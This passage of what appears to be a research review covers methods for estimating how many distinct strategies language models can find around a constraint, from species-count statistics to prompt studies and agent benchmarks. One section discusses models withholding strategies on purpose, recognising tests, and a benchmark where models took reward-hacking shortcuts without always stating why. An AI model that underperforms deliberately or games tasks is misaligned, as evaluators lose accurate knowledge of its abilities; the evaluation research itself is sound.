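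They also tested whether unusual ideas were better. Between 10 and 20 classmates rated each idea, and the researchers compared the ratings with the number of similar ideas. Ideas that resembled many others got statistically significantly higher ratings in five of ten comparisons and never significantly lower ones. The relationship was very weak, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.06. Many people may propose similar products because many people want them, but that doesn't obviously apply to ways around a barrier.

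### Estimating what a model has not shown

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed Good–Toulmin formula to estimate how many mathematical theorems language models know. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems. They looked up the answers in Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, discarded those they could not find, and treated two names as the same theorem if both led to the same page. Then they estimated how many more theorems would appear if they collected 100 times as many answers.

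The estimates changed how some models ranked. ChatGPT-3.5 had named 868 theorems and ChatGPT-4o only 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. ChatGPT-4o had more rare answers relative to its common ones, which suggested that more of its theorems had not yet appeared.

Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding part of the data. They used a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict how many new theorems the rest contained, and the predictions were close. This check supports extrapolating to at most three times the original sample, but the published totals extrapolate to 100 times. At that distance, the guarantee of Orlitsky and colleagues is too weak to be useful, even for 600,000 answers. The smoothing can also largely determine the result when there are few data. The formula uses only the first k frequency counts, and k was usually 8 for theorems. If every answer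 in a sample had appeared exactly once, the formula with k = 8 would estimate the total at almost nine times the number seen, whatever the true total was.

The totals also probably do not measure knowledge. The estimate for a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters was 1,331 theorems, compared with 241 for DeepSeek-V3 and 201 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both much more capable. The small model's estimate was probably higher because its answers varied more while the others kept repeating famous theorems, not because it knew more mathematics. The method estimates how many theorems a model would eventually list in response to a particular prompt, and the model may know many others that it would list only in response to a different prompt.

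Theorems are also easy to count because they have names. Li and colleagues say proof techniques would generally be hard to count, since a machine would have to recognise which ones a proof uses. Strategies for getting around a constraint are hard to count for the same reason.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, used both Good-Turing and Chao1 on something closer to strategies. They were looking for short instructions that improve a model's results when added to a prompt. For each of five benchmarks, they had a model propose 60 instructions in each of three runs, and grouped those that shared enough words.

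When two pieces had to share at least half of their combined vocabulary to count as the same, nearly every piece was different, and the estimated chance that the next would be new stayed close to 100%. When a quarter was enough, the same data gave totals between about 191 and 550. Depending on the cut-off, a researcher could therefore report either that the model was nowhere near running out of new pieces or that it could produce a few hundred distinct ones.

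The estimates were unstable even with the looser grouping. For HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the estimated total was 337, but leaving out one of the three runs gave estimates from 159 to 498. Replacing the small model that proposed the pieces with a leading one raised the total to 1,061. A breadth test should detect this increase, since a stronger model may well be able to propose more pieces. The increase was about four times the largest change from leaving out a run, but a smaller difference between two models could be indistinguishable from that variation.

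Unlike Kornish and Ulrich, Spangher and colleagues found that on four of five benchmarks, pieces the model proposed only once improved results more than pieces it proposed three or more times. On HotpotQA, the average gain was 0.027 for pieces proposed once and 0.004 for those proposed three or more times. Someone who stops sampling early may therefore miss some of the most useful answers.

### Software testing as species discovery

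The most extensive test of these estimators outside ecology comes from software fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a fault. If it finds nothing in a week, the tester still does not know whether the program has no faults or the fuzzer needed more time.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed treating each input a fuzzer tries as a captured animal, and each kind of behaviour, such as a path through the program's code, as a species. A tester can then estimate how many kinds of behaviour exist, how much longer it would take to see another 10% of them, and how likely the next input is to reveal a new one. As long as any fault would show up as a new kind of behaviour, the last estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a fault, which makes it useful even when the fuzzer has found none.

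Böhme tried this on six programs, with a combined running time of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as testing went on. This was encouraging because the formulas assume independent samples, while the fuzzer used what it had learned from earlier inputs to choose later ones. However, a fuzzer can produce far more inputs than anyone is likely to collect and score in a breadth test, so these results are weak evidence about estimates from 100 samples. The estimates also apply only to inputs that the fuzzer would generate, and a person who searches deliberately may find a fault much sooner.

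### Comparing two lists

Another way to estimate what is missing is to compare two lists of the same thing. Ecologists catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the population. Kornish and Ulrich mention that Laplace reportedly used this idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the population of France in 1802. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ animals and m animals are in both, the estimated population is

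N = n₁n₂ / m.

The two catches could be strategies from two models or from two teams of people. Suppose one model lists 20 strategies, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the models have found 25, so about 5 are missing from both lists. The formula is biased when the numbers are small. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions a common correction, the Chapman estimator (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 29.5 here.

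The method assumes that every strategy is equally easy to find and that the two models find strategies independently. Language models probably violate both assumptions, because they learn from much of the same text. Suppose a task has 60 strategies, and people have published 40 of them online but never written about the other 20. Two models each list 20 of the published ones, chosen independently, and 10 are on both lists. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. The lists contain 30 different strategies between them, so the estimate implies that 10 are missing, when in fact 30 are. The estimate leaves out the 20 unpublished strategies because neither model listed any of them.

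The results of Yang and colleagues show how large this error can be, because the 217 reference strategies are known. The four models found 130, 150, 128 and 100 of them. If each model's misses had been independent of the others', all four would have missed about

217 × 0.40 × 0.31 × 0.41 × 0.54 ≈ 6.

All four models missed the same 42 strategies. Someone with only the four lists who assumed that the models' misses were independent would have estimated a total of about 176, one more than the 175 the models found between them. Differences between areas of mathematics do not explain the gap. In geometry alone, all four models missed the same 15 of 53 strategies, whereas independence predicts about 3.

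Shared training data may be one reason, since the problems and many of their solutions are online. Some strategies may also be hard to find, for people as well as models. The data aren't enough to separate these explanations, but either would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Conversely, if two teams agree to explore different kinds of solution, their lists will overlap very little and the estimate will be too high.

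Comparing a model with a group of people, or with a model trained on very different data, should reduce the bias. Capture-recapture can also help with planning when its estimate of the total is unreliable. *Pragmatic Estimation of Sample Size for Number of Interviews for PRO development* (2023) applies it to the topics people raise in interviews, to budget for the remaining ones, without treating the estimate as definitive.

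### When the estimates fail

All these methods need independent samples. When a model writes one long list, the earlier entries stay in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, asked GPT-4 for about 1,200 product ideas in a single session with the earlier ideas in context. About 14% were repeats, and Kornish and Ulrich's formula gave an estimated total of around 3,700 ideas. That estimate would be too high if the model repeated itself less than it would have in separate sessions, as it may have done. Across separate sessions, it often repeated ideas. A collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times among about 1,200 ideas.

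Dependence can also make the estimates too low. Pananjady and colleagues analysed a process that usually repeats its last answer and occasionally picks again at random. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely strategies and a model makes a fresh pick one time in ten. In 100 samples it will show about 11 strategies, so nearly 99% of fresh picks would be new. But most of those 11 will have appeared several times in a row and only about one will have appeared exactly once, so Good-Turing would put the chance of novelty at about 1%. They solve this by ignoring a sample's neighbours when checking whether its strategy appears elsewhere.

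For a breadth test, starting a new session for each sample is simpler. If each session produces a list, the researcher can treat the list as the sample and count how many lists each strategy appears in. Böhme describes versions of the estimators for samples that contain several species.

Very rare strategies are harder to count. Suppose the model in the example with 100 samples also has 1,000 other strategies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a sample. Together they would appear in about one sample in a thousand, so 100 samples would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Chao1 would then still give 42, although the true total would be more than 1,000. Good-Turing's estimate of the chance that the next sample contains a new strategy would hardly be affected, because these strategies add only 0.1 percentage points to that chance. But when the chance is tiny,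 Good-Turing can be wrong by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator avoids this without assumptions about how common the types are.

Methods that estimate the total number of strategies therefore have to assume that no strategy is rarer than some limit. Researchers can instead choose a limit and count only the strategies that a model gives at least once per 1,000 samples on average. Each of those strategies has at least a 95% chance of appearing in 3,000 independent samples, so the observed list will contain nearly all of them.

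## How varied are the plans a model lists, and how much depends on the asking?

A saturation curve describes one model answering one prompt, and a different prompt might produce many more strategies. Researchers have measured how much models repeat themselves and how much the wording of a prompt matters. Most of their tasks ask for names, metaphors or product ideas and have no constraint to escape, so the results are only indirect evidence about breadth.

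### How often models repeat themselves

Zhang and colleagues gave twenty models each of NoveltyBench's 1,100 prompts ten times and counted the functionally different answers. Most models from the leading companies gave fewer than three per prompt, with GPT-4o averaging 2.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. When GPT-4o was asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, three of five sample answers were spellings of "Silver Mist". The eight researchers each suggested a different name: Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. They all worked or studied at one university, so a broader group would probably have varied more.

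Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.66 different answers, the middle one 3.25 and the largest 3.03. In the Llama 3 family, the smallest model gave 6.74 and the largest 3.20, though a mid-sized one gave only 2.49. OpenAI's models were an exception, with GPT-4o giving slightly more varied answers than GPT-4o mini. Some of the small models' variety came from poor answers. On a score that also rates the quality of each new answer, the smallest Llama fell behind a version eight times its size. But the smallest Gemma had the highest score of all twenty models, so poor quality does not fully explain why smaller models were often more varied.

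Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured repetition within and between models. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, drew 50 answers to each from every model, and computed the average embedding similarity among the 50. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. If models converge like this, combining their lists adds fewer new strategies than one might hope. In mathematics, for example, four models overlooked the same 42 strategies.

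Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore object to treating a similarity of 0.8 as near-repetition just because answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same prompt, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

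Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, which is closer to counting strategies. Fifteen newer models each wrote 50 answers to a request for a metaphor about time, and a language model identified what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The models produced 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, most of them rare. Nobody has shown that people would give more varied answers, and comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

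Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, include a human comparison and results for a model from 2026. They collected ideas for fitness products from 99 people and from 99 separate sessions with each model. They labelled every idea by the area of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, using 28 categories in all. To see where sessions started, they looked at the first ideas from groups of ten.

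Ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, ten sessions with GPT-4o covered 8.7, and ten with GPT-5.6 Sol 4.2. Every idea belongs to three categories, so ten identical ideas would cover only three. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore began nearly every session with a similar kind of idea.

Some newer models list more varied ideas than older ones. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, had models released between March 2023 and February 2025 write lists of 100 product ideas for college students. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between ideas. The oldest version of GPT-4 scored 0.585, while GPT-4 Turbo, released a year later, scored 0.756, close to the 0.773 for ideas from students. But OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 0.495 because so many of its ideas were desk organisers.

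The two sets of results are compatible, because a model could begin every list with the same idea and still vary the rest. A researcher who collects one idea per session would see only the repetition. This is also why tests that score variety within one answer, such as naming ten unrelated nouns, did not predict output diversity.

### Why the answers are so similar

The most common explanation is training on human preferences. Once a model has learned to continue text, developers collect people's ratings of its answers and train it to give highly rated answers more often. A standard version of this training maximises the average rating, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y and r(y) is its rating, the best solution is

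p(y) ∝ p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model starts with ten equally likely strategies, and people rate one of them one point higher than the rest. If β is 0.25, training multiplies that strategy's weight by e⁴, or about 55, and its share of the answers rises from 10% to 86%. Ten fresh samples would contain about 6.5 different strategies before training and about 2.3 afterwards. The model can still produce all ten, but nine are now so rare that a small sample will miss most of them.

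The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Deng and colleagues argue for it without testing it, as do Zhang and colleagues. Schapiro and colleagues came closer to a test, finding that five models used far fewer different words after instruction tuning. But instruction tuning typically combines preference training with imitation of example answers, so the comparison does not show which of the two reduces variety. Preference training can also make more answers valid, as it did for the programs that Shypula and colleagues tested, so its effect on breadth depends on whether this gain outweighs the loss of variety.

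Deng and colleagues also blame pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text written by a vast number of people. Each person knows only a small part of what humanity knows, so different people start from different places. A birdwatcher, for example, might think of a hiking app that follows migration routes. But every session with a model starts from the same mixture of everybody's knowledge.

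However, mixing alone can't explain the repetition. If one person in ten would suggest the birdwatching app, a model that reproduced the mixture exactly would suggest it in one session out of ten, and over many sessions its answers would be as varied as the crowd's. Something else must be pushing the model towards the most common answers, and preference training is a plausible cause.

GPT-4o can still produce the missing ideas when it is given personas. Deng and colleagues began each session by assigning it the viewpoint of a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The first ideas from ten such sessions covered 14.1 categories, about as many as the first ideas from ten people.

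Lists may also become narrower as they grow, because what a model has already written affects what it writes next. People have a similar problem, which psychologists call fixation. Deng and colleagues measured it by counting how many new categories, out of a possible three, each further idea added. Both GPT-4o and people added about 1.02. The model was therefore no more repetitive than a person within a session, and the gap between them came from how the sessions started.

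Jiang and colleagues consider it unclear why different companies' models are similar, but suggest that developers may use the same data or train on text that other models wrote.

### How much the prompt changes the count

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had twelve models list uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and collected 100 answers to each prompt from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 15 ideas when the prompt called it the most creative person on the planet, and 76 when the prompt told it to think step by step about the bottle's physical features before listing anything. The table shows the average number of ideas from four of the models.

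| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | "Most creative person" | Plain prompt with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 216 | 248 | 55 | 149 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 66 | 51 | 19 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 76 | 15 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 15 | 10 | 11 |

To separate the influences on these numbers, Haase and colleagues described the number of ideas that model m gives to prompt p in run r as

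Yₘₚᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₚ + (αβ)ₘₚ + εₘₚᵣ.

The terms are the overall average, the effect of the model, the effect of the prompt, the effect of the particular combination of model and prompt, and chance. Differences between models accounted for 51.25% of the variance, prompts for 4.22% and chance for 33.70%. The remaining 10.83% came from prompts that affected some models differently from others.

The 4.22% is small, despite the fivefold range for Claude, because the models differ even more from one another. Over all prompts, GPT 5.2 averaged 158 ideas and Mistral Nemo 11. The choice of prompt still matters for the counts: averaged over all twelve models, the creative persona cut the list from 58 ideas to 20. The models rank in much the same order under most of the prompts, but the number of ideas they list changes greatly.

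Chance also affects some models' lists more than others'. The published standard deviations imply that GPT 5.1 and two versions of Qwen 3 accounted for more than nine-tenths of the chance variation. With the plain prompt, GPT 5.1's lists had a mean length of 216 and a standard deviation of 132, while Gemini 3 Pro's had a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 2.6. One list may therefore be enough to estimate Gemini 3 Pro's usual output, but estimating GPT 5.1's requires many.

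None of the prompts asked for as many ideas as possible, so the study measured how many ideas models list by default. It also counted individual ideas, so 76 uses for a bottle may represent far fewer mechanisms. The prompt that gives the longest list may not give the most unusual ideas. The creative persona shortened the lists but raised the average originality rating from 3.49 to 3.89 out of 5.

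### One long list or many fresh starts

Terwiesch and colleagues compared several ways of getting product ideas from GPT-4o, each time scoring a pool of 100 ideas.

| Procedure | Diversity |
|---|---|
| One idea per fresh session | 0.452 |
| Lists of 100 ideas | 0.679 |
| Lists of 100, each prompt with a random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.698 |
| Lists of 100, each prompt with a random design constraint | 0.735 |
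| Lists of 100, each prompt with a random persona | 0.757 |
| Ideas from students | 0.773 |

The model produced by far the least varied pool of ideas when asked for each one in a new conversation, where it could not see its earlier ideas. Zhang and colleagues also found that continuing a conversation increased variety. When they asked three models for a different answer each time, with the earlier answers still visible, the models' answers were roughly as varied as those of the eight people. Paraphrasing the prompt, or telling the model to give every user a unique answer, barely increased variety.

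The metaphors about time show that lists can add variety. Most of the 750 answers contained one metaphor, but 132 offered several. Of the 37 things the models compared time to, 26 appeared only in those 132 answers, so a researcher who allowed just one metaphor per answer would have missed them.

A long list thus shows more strategies, but the statistical estimates need independent samples, so collecting many separate lists is a good compromise.

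In 2024, Meincke and colleagues compared 35 ways of prompting GPT-4 for product ideas. They measured the average similarity between ideas, so lower figures mean more variety. The basic prompt scored 0.377. Telling the model that it was Steve Jobs gave 0.368, and telling it that it was a boring person gave 0.383. Offering a tip or threatening to turn the model off made almost no difference. Showing the model how similar its ideas were gave 0.432, the least variety of any prompt.

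A step-by-step prompt did much better, at 0.255, close to the students' 0.243. It had the model write 100 short titles, then make them bolder and more different, and only then describe the products. But the researchers ran this prompt on a newer version of GPT-4 than they used for most of the other prompts, so part of the gain may have come from the newer model.

In longer runs that used the newer version for both prompts, the step-by-step prompt raised the estimated total from about 3,700 ideas to 4,700. Its advantage was clearest in the first 500 ideas and disappeared after about 750. The analysis excluded about 15% of the step-by-step runs, in which the model rated its titles as bold enough and left them unchanged.

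In the 2026 study, personas did better than step-by-step prompting. The main difference is probably that the researchers no longer gave every session the same famous person, and instead used twenty invented people, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, with a separate list of ideas for each. A single persona shifts all the ideas in the same direction, so using twenty spreads them out. More eccentric personas, including Martians, did not reliably help, because their ideas were further from the students' ideas but still formed clusters. Telling the model twice to make its ideas bolder lowered the score to 0.575, partly because it added a scent to many of the products.

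Personas and step-by-step prompts seem to solve different problems, so combining them should help. Deng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by counting how many combinations of their three kinds of category appeared in 830 ideas. GPT-4o's ideas covered 85 combinations by default, 152 with the step-by-step prompt, and 240 when ordinary personas were added to that prompt, compared with 196 for people's ideas.

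Giving the model a persona reduced the number of new categories each further idea added from 1.02 to 0.88, because the model stayed within that person's interests. Adding the step-by-step prompt raised the number to 1.07. The same instructions did not help people, who covered 184 combinations. Researchers comparing a model with people should therefore give both the same instructions, and also report how each does without them.

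Some of these gains may be smaller than they look, because embedding distance responds to wording. In one example from Deng and colleagues, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Two people's nearly identical advice about eating fruit had a similarity of only 0.37. They found that the gap between GPT-4o and people was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as when measured with their own categories.

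Terwiesch and colleagues are less worried about this because 80% to 90% of the gap between people and GPT-4 remained after a model rewrote all the ideas. The two groups agree that a gap exists but disagree about its size.

Schaeffer and colleagues saw the same problem when they changed prompts. Casting the model as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one embedding measure of variety. The effective number of ideas, expressed as the equivalent number of equally common ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not a statistically significant change, though the most common idea became less dominant. A prompt can make answers look more varied without adding many new ideas, so researchers choosing a prompt for a breadth test should compare how many mechanisms each one produces.

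Drawing more ideas and adding a second model are simpler ways to widen the search. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased GPT-4o's pool from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the model's nearest idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478, and it was still falling at 1,000. The distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell more slowly, from 0.762 to 0.711. Mixing ideas from four companies' models gave a diversity of 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students'.

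### When a model declines or holds back

Prompts and sampling affect which strategies a model lists when it answers in full. When it refuses, the scorer has to decide how to count the refusal. Suppose a model refuses in 60 of 100 sessions, and the other 40 lists average five strategies each, with nine different strategies in total. The average is two if refusals count as empty lists and five if they are left out. The breadth, or number of different strategies, is nine either way. Reporting the refusal rate separately avoids mistaking caution for a lack of ideas. Partial refusals are harder to notice, because a model can politely offer a few bland suggestions and leave out the rest.

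Deliberate underperformance would look much the same, and the estimators for unseen strategies cannot correct for it. A model might be able to list 30 strategies but consistently withhold ten. If each of the other 20 appears many times in the samples, no strategy will have appeared only once, so Chao1 will estimate the total at 20. The saturation curve will be flat, just as it would be for a model that could list only those 20.

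One check is to show the model valid strategies that it did not list and ask whether they would work. If it recognises nearly all of them, it may have left them out deliberately. But it may also be better at recognising strategies than at coming up with them, as people often are, so this check can raise suspicion but can't show which explanation is right.

The UK AI Security Institute searched test transcripts and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming without being prompted to, but a model may underperform without writing down its reasons. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied a different behaviour, but its results suggest how much such a search could miss. It gave models tasks that they could complete either honestly or with a shortcut. Models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes in which they used a shortcut, so a search for stated reasons would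 have missed the other 28%.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and answer differently from how it would in ordinary use. A request for thirty ways to free a table-tennis ball from a pipe is clearly a test. Recognising this would bias the count downwards only if the model also tended to hide its abilities, and it has little reason to do so on a harmless puzzle. It might instead try harder, as students usually do in exams. Researchers can still leave out needless clues. Thaman's instructions, for example, did not mention evaluation or monitoring.

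Shortcuts illustrate the difference between what models can do and what they tend to do. Across 13 models, Thaman found rates of shortcut use from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also the model that listed up to 76 uses for a bottle. Models with rates near zero used shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks, so their low rates did not mean they couldn't find any. Thaman tested each model on only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks. Even if a model used no shortcuts in 75 independent runs, its true rate could be almost 4%.

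Harmless stand-in tasks, such as the pipe and the hanging cords, are the simplest way to avoid refusals. But the strategies a model lists also depend on what it knows, and it may know a lot about balls and pipes and little about the subject that worries an evaluator, or the reverse. Researchers could test how much this matters by using harmless tasks from several specialist fields, such as plumbing, sailing and beekeeping. If the ranking of models changed from field to field, results on a household puzzle would be weak evidence of how models would do in an untested field.

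A second remedy is to test a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse. This allows more realistic tasks, but outside researchers usually need the developer's help to get such a version. The extra training may also change more than refusals, so a count from the altered version may not match what the released version could do. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model and differ in their later training, and Thaman found shortcut rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The altered version may also still hold back in less obvious ways than refusing.

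Researchers can also use several prompts and report the highest count. This suits a measure of capability, because a model that lists twelve valid strategies under any prompt can list at least twelve. In Haase and colleagues' data, using each model's best prompt instead of the plain one raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's count from 45 ideas to 76. The ranking of the twelve models hardly changed, except that OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B dropped from fifth to seventh.

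The highest of several noisy results tends to overestimate typical performance, especially for erratic models. If GPT 5.1's list lengths followed a normal distribution, the longest of ten answers to the plain prompt would contain about 420 ideas on average, almost twice the mean. Every model should therefore get the same number of prompts and runs. Researchers can choose the best prompt from one set of runs and report the count from a new set. They can also combine the valid strategies from all the prompts. The combined count is at least as high as the best single prompt's count, and it is higher when other prompts bring out strategies that the best one missed.

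## Can an agent find more than one way to its goal while acting?

A model writing a list can name thirty strategies without committing to any of them, but an agent has to choose one, try it, see the result and choose again. The agent may stop at the first strategy that works, or keep returning to one that doesn't, even if the same model could have listed many others.

### Why acting can narrow the options

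An agent with one workable strategy has little reason to look for a second. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, studied this with a game in which an agent must open nine to eleven locked doors. Each time the agent examines a door, a random key and a shard fall out. It can keep examining doors until it has every key, or it can combine two particular kinds of shard into a machine that supplies any key. Its chance of winning is

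S = CRE + G,

where C is the chance that it gets both shards, R the chance that it then builds the machine, E the chance that it wins after building it, and G the chance that it wins without building it. Larger models generally won more often, but they were less likely to build the machine once they had the parts.

In a second test, models did long division and could call several unlabelled tools, one of which returned the answer. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters usually worked by hand and found the right tool only 2% of the time. When the prompt said that exactly one tool could solve the problem, the model found it 60% of the time. It could explore the tools but tended not to, which was reasonable because it could usually do the division without them. Observing an agent that is free to choose therefore shows how readily it looks for alternatives. To learn how many alternatives the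 agent can use, a tester has to block the ones it has already used.

The record of earlier steps can also narrow an agent's options, because the agent reads it before each new step and tends to imitate it. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on eight interactive tasks. One of them, Qwen3-8B, averaged 54.4 points with the whole record and 64.9 with only the last six exchanges. GPT-4o mini's average rose much less, from 64.6 to 66.0.

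A record of failed steps can make an agent less likely to change strategy than a similarly long record of unrelated steps. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a question to research, along with ten earlier steps that either followed a dead end or looked up unrelated facts. The two sets of steps had the same structure and nearly the same length. Qwen3-Next switched to the productive line of search in 87% of cases after the unrelated steps, but in only 23.5% after the dead end. Most stronger models were less affected. The dead end reduced switching by 15 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the agents that another assistant had done the earlier work made no detectable difference.

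Past success can also mislead an agent. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed how a piece of software worked without telling the agents that used it. When the documentation was incomplete, agents that had succeeded with the old version completed 23% of tasks, compared with 63% for agents with no experience. The researchers compare this to the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a familiar method when a simpler one is available. However, the software accepted outdated requests without an error message, so the agents got no warning that their method had stopped working.

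An agent may learn little from seeing an action fail. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model trying to open a mechanical puzzle box often repeated the same sequence of moves. A failed move leaves the box unchanged, so the model gets the same description again, with no new cue to try something else. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro. Limited exploration contributed to 38, and in 13 the agent repeated invalid actions despite being told that they had failed.

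Models can also describe their options correctly and still choose a bad one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, describe three cases in which a small model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), 89% of a model's explanations identified the best option, but the model did not reliably choose it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that this mismatch was the main source of error for every strong system it tested.

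### EscapeBench and its single solutions

*EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) turns room escape games into text. The agent can move between places, click on objects, apply a tool to something, combine two tools, or enter a code. Across its 36 game settings, the most efficient solution takes 108 steps on average. An agent that makes no progress for 50 actions gets help.

The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, needed 9.0 hints and 690 steps per game, while people needed 4.3 hints and 258 steps. Some failures came from giving up too soon. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the right card for a safe but clicked on the safe once and moved on.

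EscapeBench's games reward unusual uses of objects, but only the uses their designers chose. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what a bar of soap might be for, it suggested making a surface slippery, cleaning something to reveal a clue, and blowing bubbles to test for air currents. In the game, the soap loosens a rusty zip on a handbag. GPT-4o's suggestions might be sensible, but an agent that tried them would get no credit. The benchmark can therefore show whether an agent finds the intended solution, but not how many solutions it could find.

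### Four ways to deal with a beehive

Park and colleagues built their benchmark, MUTATE, on the EscapeBench software and gave each stage of a game four solutions. Six of the ten scenarios have one stage and four have two, so there are 14 stages and 56 solutions in total. In each stage, one solution uses a tool's obvious properties, another relies on a different physical or chemical principle, and two are indirect.

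In the beehive scenario, spraying the hive with pest liquid fails, and so does dialling 911. Four strategies work:

- put on protective clothing and remove the nest
- calm the bees with smoke from a newspaper
- restore the phone number on a flyer and call experts
- use a floral lure to draw the bees to a tree in the garden.

If the agent succeeds with smoke in one of its four attempts, the next prompt forbids the action that completed that solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the clothing, the smoke and the lure. Qwen3 235B used the clothing and the phone call, while GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick found only the clothing.

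The table gives the results for all ten scenarios. The last column shows another language model's judgment of how original the agents' unsuccessful actions were.

| | Solutions found | Share of 56 | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 44.75 | 79.9% | not scored |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 53.6% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 48.2% | 2.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 44.6% | 2.53 |
| Qwen3 235B | 22 | 39.3% | 2.76 |
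| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 23.2% | 2.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9 | 16.1% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7 | 12.5% | 2.60 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 12.5% | 2.28 |

The human figure comes from only four graduate students, recruited from the researchers' own laboratory and neighbouring groups. The students could remember what they had learned in earlier attempts, whereas each of a model's attempts was independent, so the gap between humans and models may partly reflect memory.

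These scores depend on how reliably an agent carries out its solutions as well as how many different ones it can think of. In a one-stage game, each successful attempt adds exactly one solution, so an agent can find all four only if it never fails.

The models also found different solutions. In the scenario-by-scenario results, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick together found 42 of the 56, far more than any one model found alone and almost as many as the average student. However, the four models had sixteen attempts per scenario between them, while each student had four.

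In these runs, the models always chose the most probable next word. If an attempt failed, there was no new solution to forbid, so the next attempt began with the same prompt and could fail in the same way. But the results were similar when Park and colleagues repeated the test with some randomness. Over three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 50.0% and GPT-5.4 averaged 47.0%.

### Original actions and different solutions

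MUTATE's second measure credits inventive attempts that fail. Whenever an agent applies a tool, combines two tools or enters a code without immediate success, the judge rates the attempt on originality, elaboration and groundedness (how well the agent's reasoning justifies the action).

Park and colleagues conclude that originality and the number of solutions found do not rise and fall together. Qwen3 235B's actions were about as original as Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but it found eight fewer solutions. Qwen3 30B scored higher for originality than Claude Haiku 4.5 but found only 7 solutions, compared with Haiku's 25. But across all eight models, the two measures correlate at 0.68. With so few models, that falls just short of statistical significance, but it does not suggest that the two are unrelated.

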